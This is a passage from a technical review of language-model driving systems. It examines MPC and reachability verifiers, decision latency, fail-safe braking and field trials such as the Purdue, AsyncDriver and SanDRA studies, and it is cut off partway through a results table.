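In the example, staying behind would then require steady braking of at least 3.2 m/s² over the three seconds. The original constraint may be a misprint, and the code may be correct. The same line also calculates another car's lane from its position along the road instead of across it, which is clearly a mistake. But the paper's claim of safety depends on this constraint. If implemented as printed, the check fails only for ranges wider than 2L, where uncertainty about the other car is greatest.

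Even the corrected condition depends on the predicted range containing the true position. In the experiment, this was true by assumption. On a road, a prediction module could guarantee it only with ranges so wide that many lanes would become infeasible and the car would often have to brake.

### Braking when no lane is feasible

If the optimiser finds no trajectory for any lane that GPT-4 proposes, the car switches to a fail-safe manoeuvre. It stays in its lane and brakes, hard if necessary, to keep a minimum distance from the car ahead.

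How hard the ego vehicle must brake depends on what the car ahead does. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 34 m/s and the leading car at 25 m/s, with 35 metres between them beyond the minimum distance. If the leading car holds its speed, braking at 1.2 m/s² is enough. If both cars brake to a standstill at the same rate, their stopping distances can differ by at most 35 metres, so that rate must be at least (1,156 − 625)/70, or about 7.6 m/s². This is emergency braking, with the ego vehicle stopping in 76 metres and the leading car in 41. If the leading car brakes harder than that, or stops abruptly in a crash, the ego vehicle must also brake harder or come closer than the minimum distance.

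The brakes must also be able to deliver such a deceleration. Farama Foundation's *Actions*, HighwayEnv's documentation on control inputs, gives a default range of −5 to 5 m/s² for continuous control. Wang and colleagues do not state their range, but if they kept the default, the fail-safe could not have preserved the minimum distance when both cars brake. With both braking at 5 m/s², the ego vehicle would use up the 35 metres in 3.9 seconds and still be closing at 9 m/s.

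The fail-safe is designed only to keep a distance from the car ahead, so it relies on the driver behind to keep enough distance and react in time. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 34 m/s. The ego vehicle brakes at 7.6 m/s², and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². By the time both cars have slowed to 25 m/s, the gap has shrunk by almost 12 metres, so a driver following 10 metres behind would hit the ego vehicle.

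The order of the steps is a further weakness. The controller computes the fail-safe only after the normal problem has become infeasible, and the printed problem does not require each accepted trajectory to leave room for it. Because the objective rewards progress, it favours driving as close to the distance limit as the constraint permits. A feasible trajectory can therefore lead to a position from which the fail-safe no longer works. Wang and colleagues mention reachability analysis and barrier methods as alternative verifiers, which could prevent this, but their case study uses only the feasibility of the MPC problem.

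### A lane change in three states

A single choice of lane does not suit dense traffic well, because drivers often edge towards the lane they want and watch whether the car behind makes room before moving in. For their second study, Wang and colleagues therefore divided the lane change into three states: Stay, Attempt and Finish. In Attempt, the ego vehicle moves to the line between the two lanes and observes the following car in the target lane. The vehicle can remain in Stay or go from Stay to Attempt, and from Attempt it can go to Finish or return to Stay.

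GPT-4 writes out three checks in its answer before proposing each transition. It checks that the state machine permits the transition and that the time to collision with the cars in front and behind is above three seconds. It also judges whether the following car is cooperative or aggressive, using that car's last three times to collision and a few examples labelled by people. A reflection module then enforces the first two checks and returns any violation to GPT-4 as feedback, but it does not check the judgement of the following car's intention. If the proposal passes, the MPC problem must still be feasible.

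This use of reflection is stricter than in *DiLu* (2023), another language-model driver tested in HighwayEnv. DiLu's reflection module uses the language model's own knowledge to correct unsafe decisions and stores the corrected versions in memory for later use.

In the paper's example, the time to collision is 3.6 seconds in front and 4.1 seconds behind. GPT-4 classifies the following car as cooperative and proposes Attempt. The proposal passes the behavioural checks, but the optimiser finds no feasible trajectory, so the car remains in Stay. In the next round, the time to collision behind is longer, the same proposal succeeds, and the car later completes the lane change. The second layer of checking was useful here because it stopped a manoeuvre that satisfied the behavioural rules but that the controller could not carry out.

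GPT-4's reasons are again weaker than its decisions. It describes 3.6 seconds as far above the three-second threshold. When it proposes Finish, it infers from the long time to collision with the car in front that the car behind is cooperative, but that time is not evidence about the driver behind.

The time threshold can miss a car that is dangerously close. Two cars at the same speed will never collide on this measure, even if they are three metres apart, so a car following that closely in the target lane would pass the check. Safety would then depend on the distance constraint in the MPC problem. That constraint would also have to cover both lanes during Attempt, since a car on the lane line can hit traffic in either.

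### The comparison with *Drive Like a Human*

Wang and colleagues compared their first design with *Drive Like a Human*, whose language-model driver also runs in HighwayEnv. In the original version of that system, which has no MPC, GPT-3.5 goes through a cycle of thought, action and observation before every driving decision. It calls software tools to list the available actions and check each for a possible collision, then speeds up, slows down, holds its speed or changes lane. Its prompt includes the previous decision so that it does not keep reversing its decisions.

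The team ran five episodes with each system, set a top speed of 40 m/s and gave both the same uncertain predictions. Their system completed all 300 control steps in every episode, for a total of 1,500 steps and more than 300 GPT-4 decisions.

| Measure | Wang and colleagues | *Drive Like a Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mean speed (± standard deviation) | 34.3 ± 7.7 m/s | 25.0 ± 5.1 m/s |
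| Mean delay per control step (± standard deviation) | 1.7 ± 2.7 s | 31.1 ± 12.2 s |

The collisions came after about 30 to 50 steps. The baseline's fifth episode ended at step 77, when a call to the language model failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to the baseline's simple safety rule, which ignores vehicle dynamics and cannot handle uncertain predictions. That is plausible, but it also means the team added a difficulty the baseline was not built for. *Drive Like a Human* reported a pass rate of over 60% in its own tests. A system that passes 60% of the time would collide in all four other episodes only about once in forty attempts, so the new conditions were probably harder than the original tests.

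The difference in speed needs similar care, because the baseline's average comes from much shorter drives. By the formula for clean records, five clean episodes are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 45% per episode. The comparison between the two systems is somewhat firmer. If they were equally safe, all four collisions would fall on the baseline's side only about once in 42 such comparisons, so Wang and colleagues' system was probably safer under these conditions.

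### What the fail-safe, the MPC and GPT-4 contributed

Wang and colleagues credit the clean record to the MPC and the fail-safe together. The MPC enforces the distances whenever it finds a solution, and the fail-safe takes over otherwise. The MPC also accounts for most of the speed, which they attribute to its objective function rewarding progress along the road. If the MPC's constraints were correct and the fail-safe always worked, the car would avoid collisions whichever lane GPT-4 chose, so picking lanes at random would be just as safe, though probably slower.

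GPT-4's contribution is therefore hard to find in the collision figures. It should appear in how well the car chooses lanes, but the evidence there is mixed. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4 change lane unnecessarily when both lanes were clear, for reasons such as more room to manoeuvre. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse, sometimes confusing longer with shorter times to collision even after getting them right earlier in the same test. Ordinary software had already computed those times and could also have compared them.

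With only three lanes, software could instead solve the fixed-lane problem once for each lane and choose the feasible trajectory with the best score. This would also remove the integer variable, and there would be no need to query GPT-4 again after a rejection. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with this method, so we cannot tell from their results whether GPT-4 improved on it. A language model might do better where the right lane depends on something outside the optimisation, such as a handwritten sign or a police officer's gesture, but the motorway tests included no such cases.

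*Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) nevertheless still uses this division of labour. A language model turns passengers' instructions into discrete decisions, and a separate MPC planner for each behaviour computes the trajectory. Here the language model interprets open-ended instructions, which could not be done by trying three lanes in turn. According to the paper, the fast control loop should also reduce the effect of the language model's delay on safety.

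Wang and colleagues' tests did not penalise the car for delay. According to the Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, HighwayEnv advances its simulation only when the software calls for the next step, so traffic in an ordinary run stands still while GPT-4 generates an answer. Computing time averaged 1.7 seconds per control step, but GPT-4 was called only once every five steps, so each new decision took about 8.5 seconds of computing. At 34.3 m/s, a real car would travel more than 290 metres in that time.

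## Language models on real vehicles: delay and local computing

By the time a language model responds, the road scene it was given has already changed. Researchers at Purdue University ran an early trial on a real car with the model in the cloud. A team from ETH Zurich and Zhejiang University later ran much smaller models on board a one-tenth-scale car.

### The Purdue field experiments

*Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system used on a 2019 Lexus running Autoware. A rider made a spoken request, such as to drive less cautiously. Speech-recognition software converted it to text, which the car sent to GPT-4 with the rider's earlier requests and feedback and a description of the weather, the speed limit and nearby traffic. GPT-4 returned a short program that set the target speed and two parameters of the path-following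 controller, which determine how far ahead on the path the car aims. Autoware handled the rest of the driving. Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* states that the language models did not drive the car but assisted its existing features.

Before running each program, the software checked its format and parameters, and discarded it if the format was invalid or the parameters were unsuitable, such as a target speed above the limit. GPT-4 took 1.43 to 1.80 seconds on average, depending on the manoeuvre, and speech recognition added about 0.3 seconds. Cui and colleagues consider this delay acceptable in non-urgent situations.

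The tests took place on a proving ground and in a stadium car park, always with a person in the driver's seat. Participants did not know whether they were riding with GPT-4 or a simple system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate", and they took over whenever they found the driving unsatisfactory. The table gives the share of trials with a takeover, in the order keyword system / GPT-4.

| Scenario | Direct request | Strong hint | Mild hint |
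|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 33% / 7% | 63% / 20% | 77% / 31% |
| Junction | 33% / 11% | 71% / 29% | 48% / 21% |
| Car park | 7% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 67% / 24% |

A typical mild hint was a rider saying that they felt motion-sick. A keyword system is unlikely to respond correctly to such a remark, so the comparison mainly shows that GPT-4 could infer what riders wanted. A takeover here indicates dissatisfaction, not necessarily danger, and the results give rates without the number of trials. *LLM4AD* (2024), a later Purdue paper with further field tests, also measures personalisation by takeover frequency.

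The safety results are less favourable. When the car did not yield at a junction, the time to collision fell to 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds for human drivers. Both are below the paper's threshold of 1.5 seconds, although the paper describes them as above it. In overtaking, the car had a shorter time to collision than the human drivers (2.63 against 3.26 seconds) but a higher overall driving score, because the score only reflects whether the time is above the threshold.

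*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reran the published Purdue code with several language models. It reports safety-relevant failures even under ideal test conditions, but does not estimate how often they would happen in everyday driving.

### How old a decision is when the car acts on it

At 30 m/s, a car travels 51 metres during a 1.7-second call to the model. If the software sends the next request as soon as an answer arrives, the car uses each answer for another 1.7 seconds. With a delay of τ, the age of the current decision, measured from its request, therefore rises from τ to 2τ and averages 1.5τ. Just before its replacement arrives, the decision is 3.4 seconds old and the car has travelled 102 metres since the request.

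A trial on a full-size electric van confirms this arithmetic. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a large driving model that took 1.50 seconds to produce each plan and delivered one every 1.5 seconds. The formula predicts an average age of 2.25 seconds, and they measured a median of 2.26. Longer cycles increase this age. In VLM-MPC, which took 3.42 seconds to answer and made a new request every five seconds, the settings could be 8.4 seconds old before they were replaced.

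Part of the change during the delay is predictable. The software knows how far its own car has moved, and it can extrapolate the position of a lorry at steady speed. As Huang and colleagues point out, extrapolation removes the error completely if the scene changes at a known, constant rate. The danger comes from what other drivers do unexpectedly. If another driver starts braking at a rate a just after the request goes out, that car's position after t seconds differs from the extrapolated one by

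$$\Delta x=\tfrac12 a t^2.$$

Doubling the delay quadruples the error, so for braking at 5 m/s² the error grows from 7 metres after 1.7 seconds to 29 metres after 3.4 seconds.

A request to drive more gently can remain valid for the whole trip. The Purdue team gave GPT-4 mostly decisions of this kind, for which a delay of 1.7 seconds does little harm.

### Expiry times and checks on arrival

One remedy is to give each decision an expiry time. Suppose the model recommends moving in behind another car with 10 metres to spare, and that car could brake at 5 m/s². Solving the equation for t gives

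$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 10}{5}}=2\ \text{seconds}.$$

After two seconds, the other car could also be 10 m/s slower, so a careful designer would choose a shorter limit. An answer that took 1.7 seconds would be usable for at most 0.3 seconds. The limit has to be measured from when the sensors record the scene, because measuring from when the answer arrives would ignore the time taken to produce it.

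The car also needs something safe to do once a plan has expired. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the controller stopped the van if no new plan arrived within 2.2 seconds. In another, each plan covered four seconds, and the controller then held its last command for up to 1.5 seconds before stopping the van. When the team delayed the plans by two seconds, the controller was using expired plans 44% of the time. The steering wheel swung further and further, up to 220 degrees, and the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

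A second remedy is to check the language model's decision against fresh sensor data when the decision arrives, as MPC Builder and SanDRA do. This check can detect that a gap has closed in the meantime. But if only the language model interprets gestures, the check will miss that a police officer who was waving cars through has since raised a hand. Decisions that depend on information only the language model interprets therefore also need an expiry time. The Purdue check compared the target speed with the speed limit, which rarely changes within two seconds, so it offered little protection against old information.

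### AsyncDriver: a fast planner that does not wait

A third remedy is to let a fast planner drive and add the language model's advice whenever it becomes available. *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving*, by Chen, Ding and colleagues, describes such a system, AsyncDriver. Its fast planner builds on an existing network, GameFormer, and produces an eight-second trajectory ten times a second. Its language model, Llama2-13B, has 13 billion parameters and receives the map, the positions of other road users and route instructions such as a right turn in 111 metres.

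The language model doesn't write an answer. The software takes the list of numbers the model has computed internally at the end of its input, called a feature, and feeds it into each layer of the planner:

$$s_{l+1}=g\cdot\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{C}}\right)V_h+\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_s^{\top}}{\sqrt{C}}\right)V_s.$$

The second term is the planner's usual attention, in which a query Q selects the relevant parts of the scene s through their keys K and values V. The first term does the same with the language model's feature h, and C is a scaling constant. The gate g starts at zero, so the language model has no effect on the planner at first, and training determines how much the planner uses it. The planner reuses the last feature until the language model produces a new one.

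Chen and colleagues tested the system in closed-loop simulation on 279 difficult scenarios. The table gives the overall score and three of its components, and higher is better for all four.

| Planner | Overall | No at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | 62.05 | 86.02 | 74.55 | 93.54 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 64.18 | 87.81 | 73.47 | 95.69 |
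| AsyncDriver | 65.00 | 85.13 | 73.48 | 94.62 |
| AsyncDriver with PDM's trajectory scoring | 67.48 | 87.63 | 76.70 | 96.77 |

AsyncDriver's language model raised the overall score, but the collision component fell slightly. With PDM's scoring added, AsyncDriver roughly matched PDM-Closed on collisions. The comparison with PDM is skewed because the team selected the scenarios in which a PDM planner had scored worst.

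Running the language model on every third frame cut the average computing time by almost 40% and lowered the score by about 1%. Even when it ran only once in 149 frames, or about every 15 seconds, the system scored more than a point higher than GameFormer. This is encouraging for delay, but it also suggests that the model's advice concerned the route and the general layout more than sudden events. Replacing the language model with an untrained network of similar width, then training that network for the task, gave a score of 63.59. About half of the gain over GameFormer therefore did not depend on what Llama2 had learned from text.

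The reported computing times include the time taken by the language model, so the tests probably show the effect of outdated advice but not the effect of a language-model call that is still running when the planner needs its next frame. AsyncDriver also has no verifier to catch unsafe trajectories, which the planner can produce even if it never waits for the language model.

### Baumann and colleagues: a compressed model on a scaled car

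A local model does not need a mobile connection, but it is not necessarily faster. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (Baumann, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 7 billion, on a Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots.

The language model reads four samples of the car's position, speed and distance to the walls, covering the last two seconds, and judges whether the car is driving as instructed. If not, it writes a correction, and a second call to the model turns that correction into new parameters for the model predictive controller. The controller runs at a fixed rate and never waits for the language model.

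To make the models fast enough, the team stored each parameter in about five bits instead of sixteen. The accuracy figures below come from 1,600 yes-or-no judgements and apply to models that the team had already fine-tuned and given written hints about normal driving.

| Measure (before / after compression) | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 82.6% / 85.0% | 87.3% / 87.0% |
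| Tokens (word fragments) per second, Jetson | 4.7 / 32.5 | 2.1 / 22.1 |
| Time per answer, Jetson | 15.3 s / 4.8 s | 30.5 s / 5.5 s |
| Time per answer, desktop graphics card | 2.9 s / 0.75 s | 4.5 s / 0.91 s |

Compression hardly reduced accuracy. On the Jetson, it made Qwen2.5 produce text 10.5 times as fast, but the model completed its answer only 5.5 times as fast because it wrote almost twice as much. An answer still took 5.5 seconds, more than three times as long as GPT-4 took in the Purdue trial, though the tasks differed. Baumann and colleagues' hints give 5 to 7 m/s as the small car's normal speed. At that speed, the car travels 28 to 39 metres during one answer, and a correction needs two answers in sequence. The team names slow adaptation as a limitation.

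Baumann and colleagues say that the MPC ensures safety through its constraints, but the language model may change those constraints as well as the weights, which is a weakness in the design. In one printed example, the model is told to reverse the car and sets both the minimum and the maximum speed to −1 m/s and the maximum acceleration to −1 m/s². Taken literally, these limits conflict, because the speed limits hold the car at 1 m/s in reverse while the acceleration limit requires it to keep speeding up backwards. A designer could avoid such errors with fixed outer limits that the model can tighten but not loosen.

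In simulation, the compressed Qwen2.5 reduced the average deviation from the instructed behaviour by 47% compared with the default MPC settings. It followed a requested speed much better but did not make the ride smoother. The tests on the physical car, such as moving away from a wall or reversing after a crash, were demonstrations without measured results.

### Larger models on a full-size van

By 2026, much larger models were running on board. Huang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested models that output whole trajectories from camera images, running them on a workstation graphics card in a van. They required 95% of plans to be finished within 1.2 seconds of the newest camera image.

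This is a stricter measure than the model's computing time alone. DriveVA, the model with the highest benchmark score, computed a plan in 1.03 seconds, but handling the images and publishing the result brought the total to 1.50 seconds. Other software on the same computer also increased the delay. Alpamayo-1.5, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, took 1.3 seconds when run alone and 4.5 seconds with the van's standard software and display tools running.

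The team then tested the models on a 143-metre route with one right turn, at up to 4 m/s. DriveVLA-W0, a model with eight billion parameters, met the deadline and completed four of five trips. DriveVA and ReCogDrive missed the deadline and completed none. ReCogDrive missed it by only four milliseconds, so delay does not explain its failures. LTF, a much smaller driving network without a language model, completed all five trips.

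To isolate the effect of delay, the team held back LTF's plans by a fixed time.

| Added delay | Median age of plan in use | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3, with jerky steering |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 |

At 4 m/s, the van travels about 9 metres in 2.34 seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, so the 1.2-second deadline is of little use for judging motorway driving.

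Safety also depends on how the controller uses an old plan. In simulation, Huang and colleagues gave the SimLingo model a deadline of 0.5 seconds, shorter than its computing time, and repeated the last steering and pedal command whenever a plan was late. The car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. When they instead froze the camera image for up to three seconds but kept supplying the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed near the normal level. On the van, there were three takeovers in 6.1 minutes when the controller followed the last planned path from the current position, and four in 7.4 minutes when it repeated the last command. There were too few takeovers to tell which method is safer.

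The models of 2026 ran on board and did more in less time than the cloud model in the Purdue trial. GPT-4 took about 1.6 seconds to return a few settings, while DriveVLA-W0 typically took 0.9 seconds to produce a trajectory from images. The van drove a short route at low speed, so it is unclear how such models would perform in ordinary traffic.

### What a trial with a safety driver can show

Physical trials reveal problems that offline tests miss. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LTF on local recordings, its average error on a drive outside the training data fell from 1.12 metres to below 0.9 metres. On the road, however, the fine-tuned version drifted out of its lane on both trips, while the original version had completed all of its trips.

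Takeovers are harder to interpret because, once the driver intervenes, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of the two control methods, a rater who did not know which method was in use attributed four of the seven takeovers to errors in the plan, one to an outdated command and two to external causes. Counting all seven as failures would have hidden these differences. Replaying the recorded moment, as Heim and colleagues did, can help show whether a collision was likely.

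A safety driver is also a less reliable safeguard at higher speeds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, found that the studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In that average time, a car travels 11 metres at 4 m/s and 82 metres at 30 m/s. A trained safety driver with a foot over the brake should react faster than most of these participants, but must first notice that something is wrong.

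If the driver intervenes early, the trial also never tests the car's own fail-safe manoeuvre. To test it, the driver must wait for the software to respond. This is feasible at 4 m/s, since braking at 5 m/s² stops the car in 1.6 metres. At 30 m/s the same braking takes 90 metres, so a driver who waits may no longer be able to prevent a collision.

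## SanDRA: checking each proposed action by reachability analysis

A fail-safe manoeuvre helps only if the car starts it while there is still room to stop. SanDRA, a design from the Technical University of Munich, therefore checks actions before the car takes them. A language model ranks the possible actions, and for each one a verifier computes which positions and speeds the car could reach over the next few seconds if it took that action. The car takes the highest-ranked action that passes the check, or follows a prepared fail-safe plan if none does.

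Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) present SanDRA as the first framework to combine language models with reachability analysis in automated vehicles. Earlier that year, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) had applied the same kind of analysis to robots in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*. SanDRA's verifier computes a set that encloses every trajectory the car could drive, so a rejection does not depend on where a solver searched. In the feasibility check of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the MPC solver can fail to find a trajectory even when one exists.

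### Twelve actions written as formulas

The language model receives a text description of the lanes, the weather, the ego vehicle's motion and nearby vehicles, and sometimes a passenger's request, such as "drive faster". It returns three action pairs, each combining one of four speed actions with one of three lane actions. Software then translates each pair into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, where G means "at every step" and F means "at some step".

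| Action | Formula | Condition over the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) | Acceleration stays within 0.2 m/s² of zero |
| Accelerate | G(a > 0.2) | Acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² |
| Decelerate | G(a < −0.2) | Acceleration stays below −0.2 m/s² |
| Stop | FG(standstill) | The car ends within 0.1 m/s of zero speed |
| Follow lane | G(in current lane) | The car stays in its lane |
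| Change left or right | FG(in target lane) | The car ends in the new lane |

On a finite sequence, FG holds exactly when the condition holds at the last step. A lane change therefore passes if the car is in the new lane at the end of the horizon. The printed definition counts a car as "in" a lane as soon as any part of it overlaps that lane, so one wheel across the line would be enough. The verifier may therefore approve a lane change after checking only its beginning.

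Traffic law needs the same translation. German law requires a driver to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but gives no formula for that distance. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, point out that such vague concepts are nearly impossible to check against positions, speeds and accelerations. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, combined the statute with court decisions and legal advice, and wrote each rule as a precise sentence that lawyers could review before turning it into logic.

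SanDRA uses three of their rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limits. It joins them to the action's formula with "and", so an action passes only if the car could carry it out while obeying all three.

### What a non-empty set proves

The exact reachable set at step k contains every state that the car could have reached by then without a collision and in line with the formula φ. The software starts from the car's current state, extends it by every acceleration within the limits, and removes the states that would overlap another road user's predicted position or break the formula. It repeats this for each step up to the horizon h. The action passes if

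$$\mathcal R_k(\varphi)\neq\emptyset\quad\text{for all }k\in\{0,\dots,h\}.$$

Computing the exact reachable set is generally infeasible, so the software computes a larger set that encloses it. It treats the car as a point that can accelerate at up to 6 m/s² forwards or backwards and 4 m/s² sideways. Under these limits alone, a car moving at 2 m/s could shift two metres to the side within a second. A real car could not, because it travels only about two metres in that time and would have to turn first.

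If the enlarged set is empty, the exact set inside it is empty too, so a rejection proves that the action has no safe trajectory under the predictions used. An approval does not prove that a safe trajectory exists, because the states left in the enlarged set may be ones that only the point could reach. Lin and colleagues describe approved actions as "provably safe", but a non-empty set cannot establish that by itself.

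A trajectory planner can close this gap by finding a path that stays inside the set and that the real car can follow, and SanDRA can pass the sets to such a planner. The closed-loop tests did not include that step. Instead, the software converted the approved action into one of HighwayEnv's standard commands. "Accelerate" might pass the check because a gentle 0.3 m/s² would be safe, while the simulator's "faster" command could accelerate the car much harder.

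Enlarging the predicted positions of *other* vehicles has the opposite effect, because it removes more of the ego vehicle's options. SanDRA's set-based prediction allows them to accelerate or brake at up to 12 m/s². If a car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s, a constant-speed prediction puts it 40 metres further on after 1.6 seconds. The set-based prediction also includes full braking, which puts it only 24.6 metres further on. After three seconds, the distances are 75 and 26 metres. This rapid widening may be why Lin and colleagues used a horizon of 1.6 seconds with set-based prediction and three seconds with the most likely trajectories.

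The prediction also covers only vehicles that the sensors have detected. In a survey of legal and logical specifications for automated driving, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) found significant challenges where the reliability of perception and legal compliance intersect. SanDRA's tests took the other vehicles' states from recordings or the simulator.

### Why lasting safety depends on the fail-safe plan

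Even an exact reachable set would show only that the car can avoid a collision until the horizon ends. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s on a single-lane road, 60 metres from a stationary queue. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 52 metres to stop. The pair "keep speed, follow lane" passes a check with a 1.6-second horizon, because the car covers only 40 metres in that time. Two decisions later, after 0.4 seconds, 50 metres remain and the car can no longer stop before the queue, but the same pair still passes.

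SanDRA computes a fail-safe plan in parallel. This plan must bring the car to a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely, for instance by handing over to a provably correct adaptive cruise controller on a motorway. The car begins a new action only if a new fail-safe plan will be available when it needs one, and otherwise carries out the plan it already has. By induction, a car that starts with a valid plan always has one, as long as other road users behave within the assumed limits.

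SanDRA takes this concept from *No More Traffic Tickets*, a tutorial in which Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues argue that a car's compliance with traffic rules can be fully controlled unless others break them. The guarantee therefore covers accidents the ego vehicle causes, not every accident it might be involved in.

The proof by induction also needs a valid starting point, but most of the simulated runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead. HighwayEnv has no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its "slower" command as the fail-safe. The experiments therefore did not test the fail-safe plan on which the proof relies. For the substitute, they set a speed step of 15 m/s and a time constant of 0.6 seconds. If the speed responds in the usual first-order way, braking starts at 15/0.6 = 25 m/s², about four times what the verifier assumes. Unless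 the simulator limits this, some of the avoided collisions may have depended on braking harder than any road car can.

### The safe-distance rule and RSS

The safe distance is the ego vehicle's stopping distance, including its reaction time, minus the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2b_{\text{obs}}}.$$

Here v and v_obs are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, b and b_obs are their strongest braking, and t_d is the reaction time. SanDRA uses a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle. The rule assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder. With 10.5 m/s² for that vehicle, the value Maierhofer and colleagues used, two cars at 25 m/s need

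$$d_{\text{safe}}=10+52.1-29.8=32.3\ \text{metres}.$$

In the earlier example, the vehicles ahead are stationary, so the last term is zero and the rule requires 62 metres. At 60 metres, it would therefore have rejected "keep speed", which the short reachability check still allowed.

The required distance depends heavily on the parameters. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed the ego vehicle could brake at 10 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, which reduces the distance at 25 m/s to nine metres. Even with these lenient values, only 63% of the vehicles in their motorway recordings complied with the rule. An automated car that keeps 32 metres will leave gaps that many human drivers would move into.

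Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a similar set of rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, under which a car may make reasonable assumptions about others but must never cause an accident. Their minimum distance is

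$$d_{\min}=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2b_{\text{obs}}},$$

with a minimum of zero. The response time ρ corresponds to t_d, and a is the strongest acceleration the rear car may apply before it responds. If a is zero, this is exactly SanDRA's formula. With a at SanDRA's limit of 6 m/s², the car could reach 27.4 m/s before it starts to brake, and the required distance grows from 32.3 to 43.3 metres. The difference matters if the ego vehicle is accelerating when the car ahead starts to brake, because SanDRA's rule counts the reaction time at constant speed.

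In SanDRA's formula, the braking term b is the hardest the ego vehicle can brake, whereas the corresponding term in RSS is the least braking with which the rear car must respond. A designer using RSS can therefore choose a value below the car's maximum and keep some braking in reserve.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap falls below the minimum. After its response time, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that obeys this rule never hits the front car, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to this case.

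Assuming the car ahead can brake harder makes the proof cover more cases, but it also makes the automated car drive more cautiously. In the RSS example, the required distance would rise to 73 metres if the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say such an assumption would prevent normal traffic flow and argue that regulators should set the assumed values.

### Three proposals at a junction

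Lin and colleagues work through one case in detail. The ego vehicle is approaching a German junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, already slowing at 2.1 m/s². There is a lane to its right and a vehicle ahead, and the passenger has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o ranks three pairs:

1. Accelerate and change right.
2. Keep speed and change right.
3. Decelerate and follow the lane.

The software checks the first pair over 25 steps of 0.1 seconds, using the most likely movements of other vehicles. The reachable set is very small at step 23 and empty at step 24, because the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covers all of it. The verifier therefore rejects the pair. With a horizon of 2.3 seconds, it would have missed this collision.

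The second pair also leads to an empty set. The third pair passes, and a planner finds a trajectory inside its reachable sets faster than it would by searching the whole space. This pair also passes with set-based prediction.

It then fails when the software adds the traffic rules. The ego vehicle is going so fast that gentle braking would not stop it in time if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. It can keep the safe distance only by braking abruptly, but the second rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. No trajectory satisfies both rules, so the ego vehicle carries out the fail-safe plan and brakes to a standstill.

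SanDRA resolves the conflict by defining any fail-safe braking as justified. Another approach is to rank the rules. In a survey of formal methods for road rules, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues give the example of putting clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit. Ranked rules could have let the car briefly break the rule on abrupt braking and continue. SanDRA requires an action to satisfy all its rules at once, so a conflict between two rules blocks the action just as an inevitable collision would.

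### Six seconds of simulated motorway

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, which has no formal verifier. Before each decision, DiLu searches its memory for similar scenes and adds the stored reasoning to the prompt. In DiLu's own tests, the model typically crashed within the first five of 30 steps when it had no stored examples. With 40 examples, the median run lasted more than 25 steps. SanDRA received no stored examples.

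The three settings were four lanes, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with the denser traffic. Each cell below lists results in that order. A run succeeded if the car completed 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, or six seconds, without a collision. The distances include only successful runs.

| System | Success (%) | Distance (m) | Fail-safe steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7 | 116.5 / 94.8 / 102.4 | – |
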